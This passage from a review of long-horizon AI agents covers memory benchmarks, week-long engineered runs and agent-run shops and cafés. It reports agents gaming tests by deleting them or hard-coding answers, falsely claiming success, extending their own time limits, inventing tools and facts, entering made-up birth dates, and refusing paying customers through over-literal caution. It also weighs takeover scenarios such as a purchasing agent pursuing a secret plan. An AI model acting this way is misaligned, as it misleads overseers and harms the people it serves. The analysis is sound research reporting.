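If the note survives, the agent still has to find it. A search for "printer" in session 15 might return ten notes about file formats and none about the date. The leading models in DyadMem put a relevant entry at the top of their results for 85 to 89 per cent of the questions, but they found less than 63 per cent of the entries they needed. Searching is harder when the task only implies what to look for, as when planning Tuesday's work depends on the printer's deadline. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy across the systems they tested was lower on tasks such as drafting an email to "my gym" than on direct questions. Most of the faulty drafts looked complete, and the agent asked the user for help in only a minority of cases.

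The search may also return the note from week one, which gives the deadline as Friday. As *PACMI* (2026) points out, an outdated note is still about the right subject, so a system that searches by meaning will keep finding it. Other notes may depend on the old deadline. If the agent had planned to check the proofs on Thursday, that plan is now wrong too, though nobody has mentioned it. The registrar might also reveal the change only indirectly, by saying that the printer will be closed from Thursday. *STALE* (2026) tests whether agents notice this kind of indirect update and revise related memories to match.

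Deleting old notes is risky because agents often delete the wrong ones. About 80 per cent of the deletions that models made in DyadMem were wrong, even though the models started from a correct store. *PACMI* proposes keeping outdated notes as history and tracking which other notes depend on them.

Finally, the agent may have the right date in its context and do nothing about it. On Wednesday it goes on importing photographs, because photographs come next on its list. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right time prospective memory. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, test it with a simulated week of 80 steps, in which an agent gets on with daily life and has to remember, for instance, to take medicine at 21:00 or book an appointment when a slot opens. They score the agent by

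F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m)

where c is the number of correct actions, w the number of wrong ones and m the number it missed. GPT-5.4 scored up to 79 out of 100. But averaged over eight models, no set-up completed more than half of the tasks carried over from an earlier day, or more than 47 per cent of those that somebody had changed. These rates are rough, because the week contains only seven tasks that carry over and 11 changes.

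### Reminders and other remedies

The simplest remedy for lost information, keeping the full history, did not improve scores when Salle and colleagues tested it. They saved the history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. The score of one older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from 38 to about 24 per cent on a test of reproducing research papers.

*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a second agent that decides when to remind the working agent of earlier information. At every step, this memory agent reads the latest eight messages, updates a store of facts and past attempts, and either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next call or adds nothing. In one airline task, a customer claimed gold status although the records showed an ordinary membership. The working agent paid compensation on the customer's word when it had no reminders,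 but relied on the records when it had them.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PRO-MEMORY, a system that stores each unfinished intention separately from the decision to act on it. It records the objective, any condition for acting, whether the action should happen once or repeatedly, and the messages that support it. When something new happens, the system can act, look for a missing fact or wait. It removes a one-off intention once the agent has acted on it, and any intention the user withdraws. In the museum's case, it would keep the instruction to send the records, attach the registrar's later message as evidence, and use the new date when deciding whether to act.

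The table gives the measured effects. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

| Remedy | Agent | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory agent that decides when to remind | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| The same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
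| The same | Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| PRO-MEMORY | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PM-Bench (F1) | 52 | 76 |
| To-do list | Average of eight models | PM-Bench (F1) | 60 | 63 |
| Periodic prompts the agent can switch on | Average of eight models | PM-Bench (F1) | 60 | 65 |
| Compulsory prompt every 30 simulated minutes | Average of eight models | PM-Bench (F1) | 60 | 58 |

The gains from the memory agent are less certain than they look. With it, Sonnet completed seven more of the 85 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Opus completed two more. The memory agent itself ran on Opus 4.6, so Sonnet was also getting advice from a stronger model. When Wu and colleagues removed the memory store but kept the advice, Sonnet's success rate on τ²-Bench was about 61 per cent, almost the same as with both. The store did make results more even across the airline, retail and telecoms tasks. A smaller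 model used as the memory agent slightly lowered the working agent's score until the researchers trained it. These results are better evidence for well-timed advice than for memory, and they come from single tasks rather than work split across sessions.

The evidence is stronger that PRO-MEMORY helps agents act at the right time. Sonnet missed 57 per cent of due actions without it and 25 per cent with it, and its false alarm rate fell by more than half. In the same comparison, a reminder agent like Wu and colleagues' achieved most of the improvement, with an F1 of 73.

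Extra prompting can lead agents to make more mistakes. In PM-Bench, compulsory half-hourly prompts raised the number of wrong actions across the eight models from 199 to 489. A team of specialist agents under a coordinator checked the simulated clock, email and other sources 1,661 times, compared with 106 for single agents, but scored only 45.

### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests concern facts about a person, such as diet, memberships or taste in films. In work that lasts weeks, an agent also needs to remember the state of its plan, including which steps are complete, what the next step depends on and why it rejected an alternative. AgingBench includes software planning and project decisions, but most of its questions test recall of individual values. An agent could answer all of them correctly and still spend days on unneeded work, such as importing loan records that a museum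 no longer wants.

In Memora, DyadMem and AgingBench, the agent also reads conversations that other models generated. Unlike in MemoryArena, it doesn't have to remember its own actions or deal with their results. The sessions mostly end between one purchase or conversation and the next, so the agent rarely has to recover from an interruption halfway through a task.

A high score on a memory test is therefore not sufficient for strategic coherence, nor is it always necessary. When Salle and colleagues lowered the threshold for compaction, the harness compacted GPT-5.4's context at least 15 times in a typical run, rather than about twice at most. The model's task scores hardly changed, because the task stayed the same and the agent could reread its own files. An agent with a poor memory for conversations can do long projects if the work leaves a record of what has happened.

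Among the takeover scenarios, poor results in these tests count more against the purchasing agent's plan than against rogue replication, because the plan depends on promises made in conversation, while a replicating agent can check what it owns. Many of the poor results come from small or older models, though. In AgingBench, Claude Haiku 5.5's notes lost almost nothing over 50 sessions, which suggests that memory loss is already becoming less of an obstacle.

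## Reports of engineered runs lasting days or weeks

In 2026, several teams left agents working on a single project for a week or more. These runs were closer to the museum's three-week job than the tests described so far, because the agents went through real context resets, crashes and waits. However, the accounts are case reports, which can show that something is possible but not how often it happens. The projects also had a defined end, such as a working compiler, unlike the open-ended businesses that some agents now run.

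### A ten-day research project

Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) give one of the fullest accounts in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*. At Salesforce, they asked an agent to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning in which a model learns from attempts by an older version of itself. The finding was that training collapses if the older version is too far out of date, but that a mathematical correction prevents this. A person checked on the agent once a day.

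The harness divides the work into seven levels by time scale, from single tool calls (seconds) to the overall goal (a week). Each level has a short file summarising the level below, so the supervising agent never has to read its workers' raw output. The agents keep these files up to date by rewriting them instead of adding to them. Every number in a file is listed with its source. At the museum, a note that 12,000 entries had been checked would have had to include a source, and a later session could have looked there and found only 200.

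The supervising agent acts in "ticks". At each tick, a clock wakes it and it reads its files, applies the rules set in advance for each experiment, decides what to do, assigns work, saves its state and chooses when to wake again. The harness keeps the session open until the agent has saved its state. The clock ran for eight of the ten days and produced 211 ticks, or one every 55 minutes on average. There were 47 context resets, about one every four hours. After each reset, the agent read its saved state, then the human's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the current experiments. If its running journal was newer than the saved state, it followed the journal.

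Cheaper models did most of the work, and a stronger model reviewed it. Work that failed review went back with comments for a second attempt. If it failed again, it went to a stronger model and, if necessary, to the human. Ordinary workers ran 403 sessions, and stronger workers ran 35. About two dozen questions reached the human.

In one case, three worker sessions had failed to speed up the training of the larger model, which was taking 958 seconds per step. The supervising agent wrote six ranked hypotheses and sent a worker new directions every half hour, and the time for each step fell to 180 seconds. Later, a reviewing model that hadn't seen the earlier conversation found a way to pass a planned test without solving the task, so the agent rebuilt the test.

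The agent reproduced the finding with two sizes of model, and Nijkamp and colleagues report that it kept track of the project through every reset. They call the project "an existence proof rather than a benchmark", and it is good evidence that an agent can keep a goal, a plan and a set of records consistent for ten days and recover from interruptions. But the researchers were judging their own system and did not run the agent without its files for comparison. The agent also knew what result to expect, and a person who answers two or three questions a day can correct a plan before it goes far wrong.

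### Why clearing the context can help

Frequent context resets sometimes make an agent more coherent. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT put coding assistants in control of a body on a simulated island and told them to be curious, but gave them no task. The main experiment ran 13 agents for 30 hours each. With compaction alone, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops. Clearing the context every hour, with a five-minute warning to update the notes, helped.

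This was an observation made while building the system, not a controlled test. An agent without a task also isn't disobeying any instruction when it idles. In the main experiment, the island reset every hour, which may have given the agents a reason to start something new.

The effect is still plausible. When an agent on the island stopped, the harness prompted it to go on, and a resting agent sometimes replied repeatedly with just a full stop. A context full of such replies probably makes another one more likely, much as wrong sums led to more wrong sums in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. A summary of the context may preserve some of that pattern, but a reset removes it.

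Anthropic describes another reason, which it calls "context anxiety". Some models start wrapping up work too early as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that compaction wasn't enough, and Anthropic's engineers had to use full resets.

A reset can remove a bad habit, but it leaves false notes in place. One agent on the island had written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this, the agent built taller towers. Another deletion removed a true discovery, and an agent that had learned to make extra blocks by throwing a rock went from building six towers to two. On average, notes helped in some tasks. Agents with 30 hours' experience put 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. But the agents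 rarely deleted anything from their notes, so false beliefs would probably accumulate over several weeks.

### A compiler and a browser

Most of the well-known long runs are coding projects. In early 2026, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. If the agents worked around the clock, the average session lasted less than three hours.

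Each session began with an empty context and the same prompt. The agent read the progress files, claimed a task by creating a small text file, did the work, merged it with the other agents' work and ended its session. No agent was in charge, and each usually picked the next most obvious problem, using failing tests to see what remained to be done. The two-week plan therefore existed mostly in the tests, and no single agent had to maintain it.

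Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code but spent much of the project improving the tests. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. Later, all 16 agents got stuck on the Linux kernel because they were fixing the same fault and overwriting one another's repairs. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the new one, so that each agent could look for a different fault. This method would not have worked on a project that had no established program to use as a reference.

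The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code, passes 99 per cent of most test suites and can build a working version of Linux. It still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its programs run more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults, but the fixes kept breaking other parts, and he concluded that the project had nearly reached the limit of the model's ability.

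Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used many more agents to build a web browser. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the failed attempts that came first. A single agent lost track of the work and kept announcing success. Then 20 agents of equal rank coordinated through a shared file, but they spent so long waiting to edit it that they did only as much work as one to three agents would have. They also avoided the hard tasks. In the design that worked, planning agents divide the project into tasks for workers, which know nothing about the rest of the project. When each worker finishes, it writes a handoff that includes its concerns and any departures from the plan.

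The longest browser run lasted about a week. Around 2,000 agents were working at its peak, Lin says in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview published by Willison (2026). People could stop a run but not steer it, though between runs they rewrote the instructions, for example to forbid certain existing software libraries.

In the interview, the browser displayed GitHub, Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. It couldn't run JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because one agent had disabled JavaScript support while others were still building it. Another agent had brought in an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap. Both were reasonable temporary measures, but a later agent has to know about them to reverse them.

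Outside reviews were less favourable. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) reported that automatic checks were failing and that independent attempts to build the browser produced dozens of errors. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5 per cent of systems the firm sees, and estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in well-built software. The firm sells the tool it used for this analysis. Cursor never presented the browser as a finished product.

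Lin says Cursor tolerated small errors because demanding perfect code at every step brought the whole system to a halt, as many agents rushed to repair the same small fault. Other agents soon fixed the errors, and Lin reports that the error rate stayed steady. The two-state model predicts a steady error rate when departures from the track balance returns to it, though Lin doesn't publish the rates.

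A longer project moved Cursor's own code from one interface framework to another. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the move took more than three weeks and involved about 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The resulting code passed the automatic checks but still needed careful human review.

### Ten weeks of experiments

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), from University College Dublin, describes the longest of these runs, in which one agent designed an unusual type of image-recognition network. The agent ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks, logging the reason for each one and its result. It was inactive for much of that time because it stopped after submitting an experiment and resumed only when the results were ready. Half of the substantial experiments took more than about two and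 a half hours, and the longest took six days.

Safdar and Saadeldin list every human intervention, seven in all apart from starting and ending the project. For instance, they told the agent to stop constantly checking whether its experiments had finished, and later required it to read the whole log at the start of every session. They didn't choose individual experiments, but they suggested five directions for the last phase, and the agent tried versions of all of them.

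One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the total improvement on a standard image test. The agent then made little progress for dozens of experiments, until the researchers let it search the literature and change more of the code. Several things changed at once, so the run doesn't show which helped.

Throughout the run, the agent preferred small changes to bold ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to a rule in the harness. The agent had to keep a change if it beat the best result so far and otherwise undo it. If a better design required two changes, and the first made the network worse until the second was in place, the agent would undo the first and never reach the second. It followed the rule for weeks without finding a way around it. In Shi and colleagues' terms, the agent had operational coherence for ten weeks, but people supplied part of the strategic coherence.

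*Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a mathematical project from autumn 2026 that produced 120 new records in a few days, 97 of them for packing shapes into a container. At the end of a session, the agent writes a handover note. It also records abandoned approaches and the reasons for dropping them, which the museum's agent did not do when it decided not to merge the artists' names. A fixed program checks each claimed record, so the quality of the results is much clearer than in the browser project.

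| Project | Length | Agents | Human involvement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a finding (Nijkamp and colleagues) | 10 days | One supervisor and its workers | Daily check, about two dozen questions | Finding reproduced |
| Compiler (Carlini) | 2 weeks | 16 | Improved tests throughout | Builds Linux, with gaps |
| Browser (Lin) | About 1 week | About 2,000 at peak | None during a run; new instructions between runs | Displays pages; hard to maintain |
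| Network design (Safdar and Saadeldin) | 10 weeks | 1 | Seven interventions | Strong on small tests, behind the best on a large one |
| Mathematical records (Huang and colleagues) | A few days | One research system with a separate reviewer | Chose the problems | 120 records |

### Restarting correctly and deciding correctly

Over several weeks, computers restart, networks fail and messages arrive twice. Programmers increasingly handle these problems with durable execution. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes the method, the software records the result of every step that affects or consults the outside world. After a crash, it runs the program again from the beginning but skips the completed steps, using their recorded results to rebuild the program's state.

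Prakash's example is an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. If the computer crashes on the second day, the agent doesn't ask for new quotes, because the old ones are on record.

A crash can still occur after the agent sends the order but before the software records it. With no record that the order went out, the software may send it again. The usual precaution is to give each order a unique number so the supplier can ignore a duplicate. This would also have protected the museum's agent when its import of 3,000 photographs broke off partway through.

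Agents can repeat an action even without a crash. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports on five unattended research runs of 6.5 to 11.7 active hours each. In three of them, after compaction, the agent treated an old message telling it to resume work as new and extended its own time by up to 260 seconds. One agent noticed the mistake and withdrew the extension. The error did no harm in these runs, but it could lead a purchasing agent to order the same parts twice.

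Prakash also stresses that even a perfect restart doesn't ensure a good decision. Suppose the manager approves a price of $10 a part on Monday, the system goes down, and by Thursday the supplier is charging $14. The record correctly shows that the manager gave approval, so the restarted agent places the order. Durable execution is reliable because it reuses old results, but this also allows outdated results to determine new actions. The agent has to know what the approval depended on and check whether that is still true.

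The museum's agent would have had the same problem with the loan records. After every crash, durable execution would have let it resume the job where it left off, even though the museum no longer wanted the job done. The compiler and browser projects hardly tested whether agents can handle such changes, because the agents made most of the changes to the code themselves and nobody changed the goal during a run.

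### Model or harness

Nijkamp and colleagues argue that the ability to run for weeks without forgetting comes from the harness, not the model. Their campaign can't establish this, since they didn't compare it with runs that used another harness or other models. The Pokémon games that developers streamed online in 2025 left the same uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent long periods stuck in Pokémon Red. But Gemini's harness supplied more information about the map, and the harness's developer improved it during the run, so nobody could tell how much of the difference was due to the model.

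A few comparisons keep the model the same and change the harness. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making video games, first alone and then in a harness with separate agents for planning, building and checking. The game responded to the controls only in the version built with the harness. Each setup was run only once, and the harness run cost more than 20 times as much, so the extra work might have helped in almost any harness. On 30 separate programming tasks, a lighter version of Épi scored 5.4 per cent higher than OpenAI's Codex harness with the same model, at 64 per cent of the cost, but none of these tasks was a project lasting weeks.

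Changing the model also makes a large difference. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 built one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile large real programs, and Opus 4.6 built one that could compile Linux. At Cursor, Lin found that GPT-5.2 stayed focused longer than Opus 4.5, which tended to stop early and take shortcuts. Neither Carlini nor Lin says the harness stayed exactly the same, so these comparisons are less controlled than the first two.

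Anthropic's experience suggests that the harness an agent needs changes with each generation of models. Sonnet 4.5 needed context resets, but Opus 4.5 largely didn't. Opus 4.5 still needed the harness to divide its work into short stages, while Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without them. Having a separate agent check the work remained useful for the hardest parts. Each part of a harness compensates for something the model can't yet do, so it may become unnecessary as models improve.

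If a model's weights stay the same during a project, only the harness can carry information through a reset, but the model has to choose what to write down and identify notes that are no longer true. None of these studies tests several models in several harnesses on the same project for weeks, so it isn't possible to say how much the model and the harness each contribute.

The main loop of Carlini's harness is only a few lines long, and Osmani (2026), in *Long-running Agents*, estimates that a programmer could build a simple working version in an evening. A capable coding agent could presumably do so too, so dependence on a harness may offer little protection against takeover, even though people can read the files in the harnesses they build. Good feedback is much harder to obtain. Carlini's agents could compare their work with GCC, but an agent trying to win the finance department's trust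 has no such reference.

### Work that only looks finished

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) argues that unattended runs seem to succeed because their failures go unnoticed. An agent gets a step wrong, reports success and builds the next steps on the mistake. Some agents delete failing tests or write code that returns the expected answers without doing the work. To check whether passing the tests is good evidence that the code works, Gorman recommends mutation testing, in which a programmer deliberately adds faults to the code and sees whether the tests detect them.

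The compiler built a version of Linux that booted, and the browser displayed real pages, so Gorman goes too far in saying that they didn't work. But Gorman's general warning is sound, and Carlini gives a similar one, noting that it is easy to see tests pass and wrongly assume the job is done.

Anthropic found several failures of this kind. In one project, an agent built a music program whose record button switched on and off but recorded no sound. A checking agent caught the fault, but in earlier runs checking agents had identified real problems, dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Anthropic's engineers had to rewrite the checking agent's instructions several times before its judgements were reasonable.

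Developers have built some protection against tampering into their harnesses. Anthropic's earlier harness forbids agents to remove or edit tests, as Osmani reports. It also stores the list of required features in JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, according to AI Engineer (2026). Neither measure makes tampering impossible. A separate program that the agent can't change, like the one that checks Épi's records, gives stronger protection, but only for work that a program can check.

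Published successes are also a biased sample. Suppose 30 teams each attempt a week-long run with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, and successful teams are the most likely to write about their runs. Many of the reports come from companies that sell models or agents, which have another reason to publicise success. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's browser announcement had more than 6 million views. AI Council's *When Your AI Agent Runs for 16 Days Straight* (2026), which advertises a talk by the coding company Factory, gives the length of a run in its title but doesn't say what the agents built.

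The most useful reports also describe failures and human help, as Lin and Safdar and Saadeldin do. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* also gives the outcome of a whole set of runs. All five agents finished a paper and revised it after review without research advice from people, but none worked more than 12 active hours before its first draft.

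## Agents left to operate in the real world

Since 2025, several organisations have put agents in charge of businesses and other projects that, unlike a compiler project, have no planned end. The agents used real money and dealt with people who could complain, haggle or lie.

### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small self-service shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. The shop's full history would not have fit in the context window, so Claudius kept notes on information such as its cash balance.

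The shop lost money, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* lists many reasons that have little to do with coherence, since a shopkeeper with a perfect memory could make the same mistakes. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost. Customers also talked it into discounts and free goods.

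An employee pointed out to Claudius that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense when 99 per cent of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic doesn't report whether the decision was in the notes, so Claudius may have forgotten it or given in to the next person who asked. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too accommodating, but also describes memory as a substantial problem in this phase.

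On 31 March, Claudius reported a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

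Claudius then noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting in which the security team told it that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. No such meeting took place. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet never returned to selling after a similar breakdown in the simulated vending business. Claudius resumed its work, but through another false belief, which stayed in its notes. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered.

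### What helped in the second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs continued the project with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. They gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, a web browser, reminders and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. By December 2025, Claudius rarely had a week with a loss and also had machines in New York and London, according to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025).

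Anthropic counts mandatory procedures among the most effective changes. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It quoted higher prices and longer delivery times as a result, but both were more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which is apt because an agent that has to check costs before every quotation doesn't need to remember losing money on tungsten cubes.

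A second agent, Seymour Cash, helped much less. As chief executive, it was supposed to set targets and limit how much Claudius gave away to customers. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise, and Anthropic thinks it did better because its job was clearly separate.

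The two managers, Claudius and Cash, also drew each other off task. Anthropic's staff sometimes found in the morning that the two had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Stricter prompts eventually reduced both these exchanges and the discounts.

Nobody can say how much of the profit came from the newer models, because other conditions improved at the same time. Anthropic kept changing the set-up throughout, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals.

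Manipulation or ignorance caused some failures in this phase. One employee persuaded Claudius, without offering any evidence, that a whole department had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg". After another suggestion, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to restore Cash as chief executive. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids. Wall Street Journal reporters testing a machine in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Better notes would not have prevented these failures, because Claudius needed a way to check who had authority over it and whether people were telling the truth.

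### How agents lost the goal and alarmed each other

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and technology companies up to August 2025. More than 500 people had used them and sales had passed $14,000, but no agent had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by Andon Labs staff. The agents in its examples work for Vendings and Stuff, which is also the name of Claudius's business, so the two companies' reports probably describe some of the same events.

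In the report's clearest example of an agent losing track of its goal, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold every item for $1 during a "Happy Hour", including a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent estimated that filling the orders would have cost $493,345, against $40 in revenue. It also agreed to sell one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A customer had earlier asked the agent to include a trust score and a business score in every message, and the agent seemed to prioritize raising these scores over making a profit.

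After someone asked whether the prices were sustainable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and eventually cancelled the orders. Andon Labs finds that agents often recover when reminded to make a profit and to consider whether a plan is feasible. This suggests that the agents had lost track of the goal rather than deliberately overridden it. But the reminder also prompts them to think harder, so their recovery doesn't show whether they had lost track of the goal or judged poorly.

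Errors in the agents' records were harder to interpret. Agents sometimes gave customers false information about special orders, either because the correct information had dropped out of the context window or because they hadn't checked. They usually apologised when corrected. But an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and when an employee questioned it repeatedly, it invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool, a level of detail that forgetting doesn't explain.

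In the one deployment with a hierarchy of agents, the agents' messages to one another became steadily more dramatic. Once, customers asked for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could pay, and the staff didn't respond for some time. After half an hour, the chief executive agent was writing about a nuclear payment apocalypse. It also created many almost meaningless notes and tasks, which would then be part of the record it had to work from. In the worst cases of escalation, agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

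The agents' working relationships were more stable than their language. Over several months, neither of the two agents that handled daily operations tried to overrule or bypass the chief executive. Andon Labs also saw no agent refuse maintenance or resist a shutdown.

### The AI Village

AI Digest, a project that explains AI to the public, has run the AI Village since April 2025. Models from several companies each get a computer and access to a group chat, and they work on a shared goal for weeks while the public watches. The agents run for only a few hours a day and carry information forward in notes they write, so they must resume work far more often than agents in a simulated business.

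In the first month, four agents raised about $2,000 for charity. Viewers could talk to the agents at the time, so the audience deserves some of the credit. A later group organised a story reading in a San Francisco park, and about 20 people came. The agents had evidently kept to the goal and the general plan through many daily interruptions.

While preparing the reading, the agents came to rely on a 93-person contact list that didn't exist. A shared chat makes such errors hard to remove. Once one agent mentions a list, the others may copy the claim into their notes, and the next day each agent has several apparently independent reasons to believe it. Asking another agent doesn't help if both got the claim from the same message, but trying to open the file would show whether the list exists.

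### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, which also has AI agents running radio stations, opened two larger businesses in April 2026. One was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 and a corporate card. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock and hired staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

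Luna's best-documented lapse concerns a worker who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It warned the worker and arranged extra training but took no further action. Eventually Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out.

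The record had survived in this case, but nothing had prompted Luna to look for it. Luna was still issuing warnings about the lateness, but it had lost the rule that connected lateness with a consequence. Leniency is another possible explanation, because the question about whether the worker was a good fit may have prompted the recommendation as much as the policy did. Either way, a person had to notice the problem, and nobody would do that for a purchasing agent that had lost track of a secret plan.

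An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, advertised for staff and opened accounts with wholesalers. All these jobs require an agent to wait for replies and then resume work, so Mona seems to have done this well during the opening.

Mona was worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona completely forgets an old order once it drops out of the context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). That would be a record-keeping failure, and it could explain duplicate orders. Nobody has published a test of this idea, such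 as showing Mona a list of recent purchases before each order.

Forgetting doesn't explain all of the odd purchases. Mona remembered its reasons for two of them, but the reasons were bad. It bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, according to a passage from Andon Labs quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). Landymore notes that no dish on the menu used canned tomatoes. Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then proposed cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that they would probably explode.

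By early May, the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, including setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, Mona's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in.

technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, a Japanese summary of a post by Andon Labs, gives the company's own view of its progress. By the end of 2025, the best models could run vending machines at a profit. The shop and the café were both still losing money in September 2026, partly because of high rents and wages, but the company saw clear improvement with each better model. That judgement is qualitative. The losses themselves say little about coherence, since a shop in a poor location can lose money under a manager who remembers everything.

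### Starting a business from nothing

Andon Labs introduced Make Me a Million-Bench in December 2026 to let agents run businesses of their own choosing. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting for each business. They could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. The first results, published on 5 December, cover 77 hours. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the sales and losses, and *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the revenue.

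| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95, $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130, $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even without counting the cost of running the models. The ranking rewards inactivity, because Astra came first by spending little and selling nothing. The ranking can also depend on a single business. Fable's largest loss came from a same-day printing service for funeral programmes, while its other four businesses lost about $128 each on average.

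An agent has little time to forget its plan in three days, and most of the differences that Faisal reports are in judgement. Astra read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules didn't allow any. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, but it twice entered made-up dates of birth on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do. Fable found buyers through advertising, but only 1.7 per cent of people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people.

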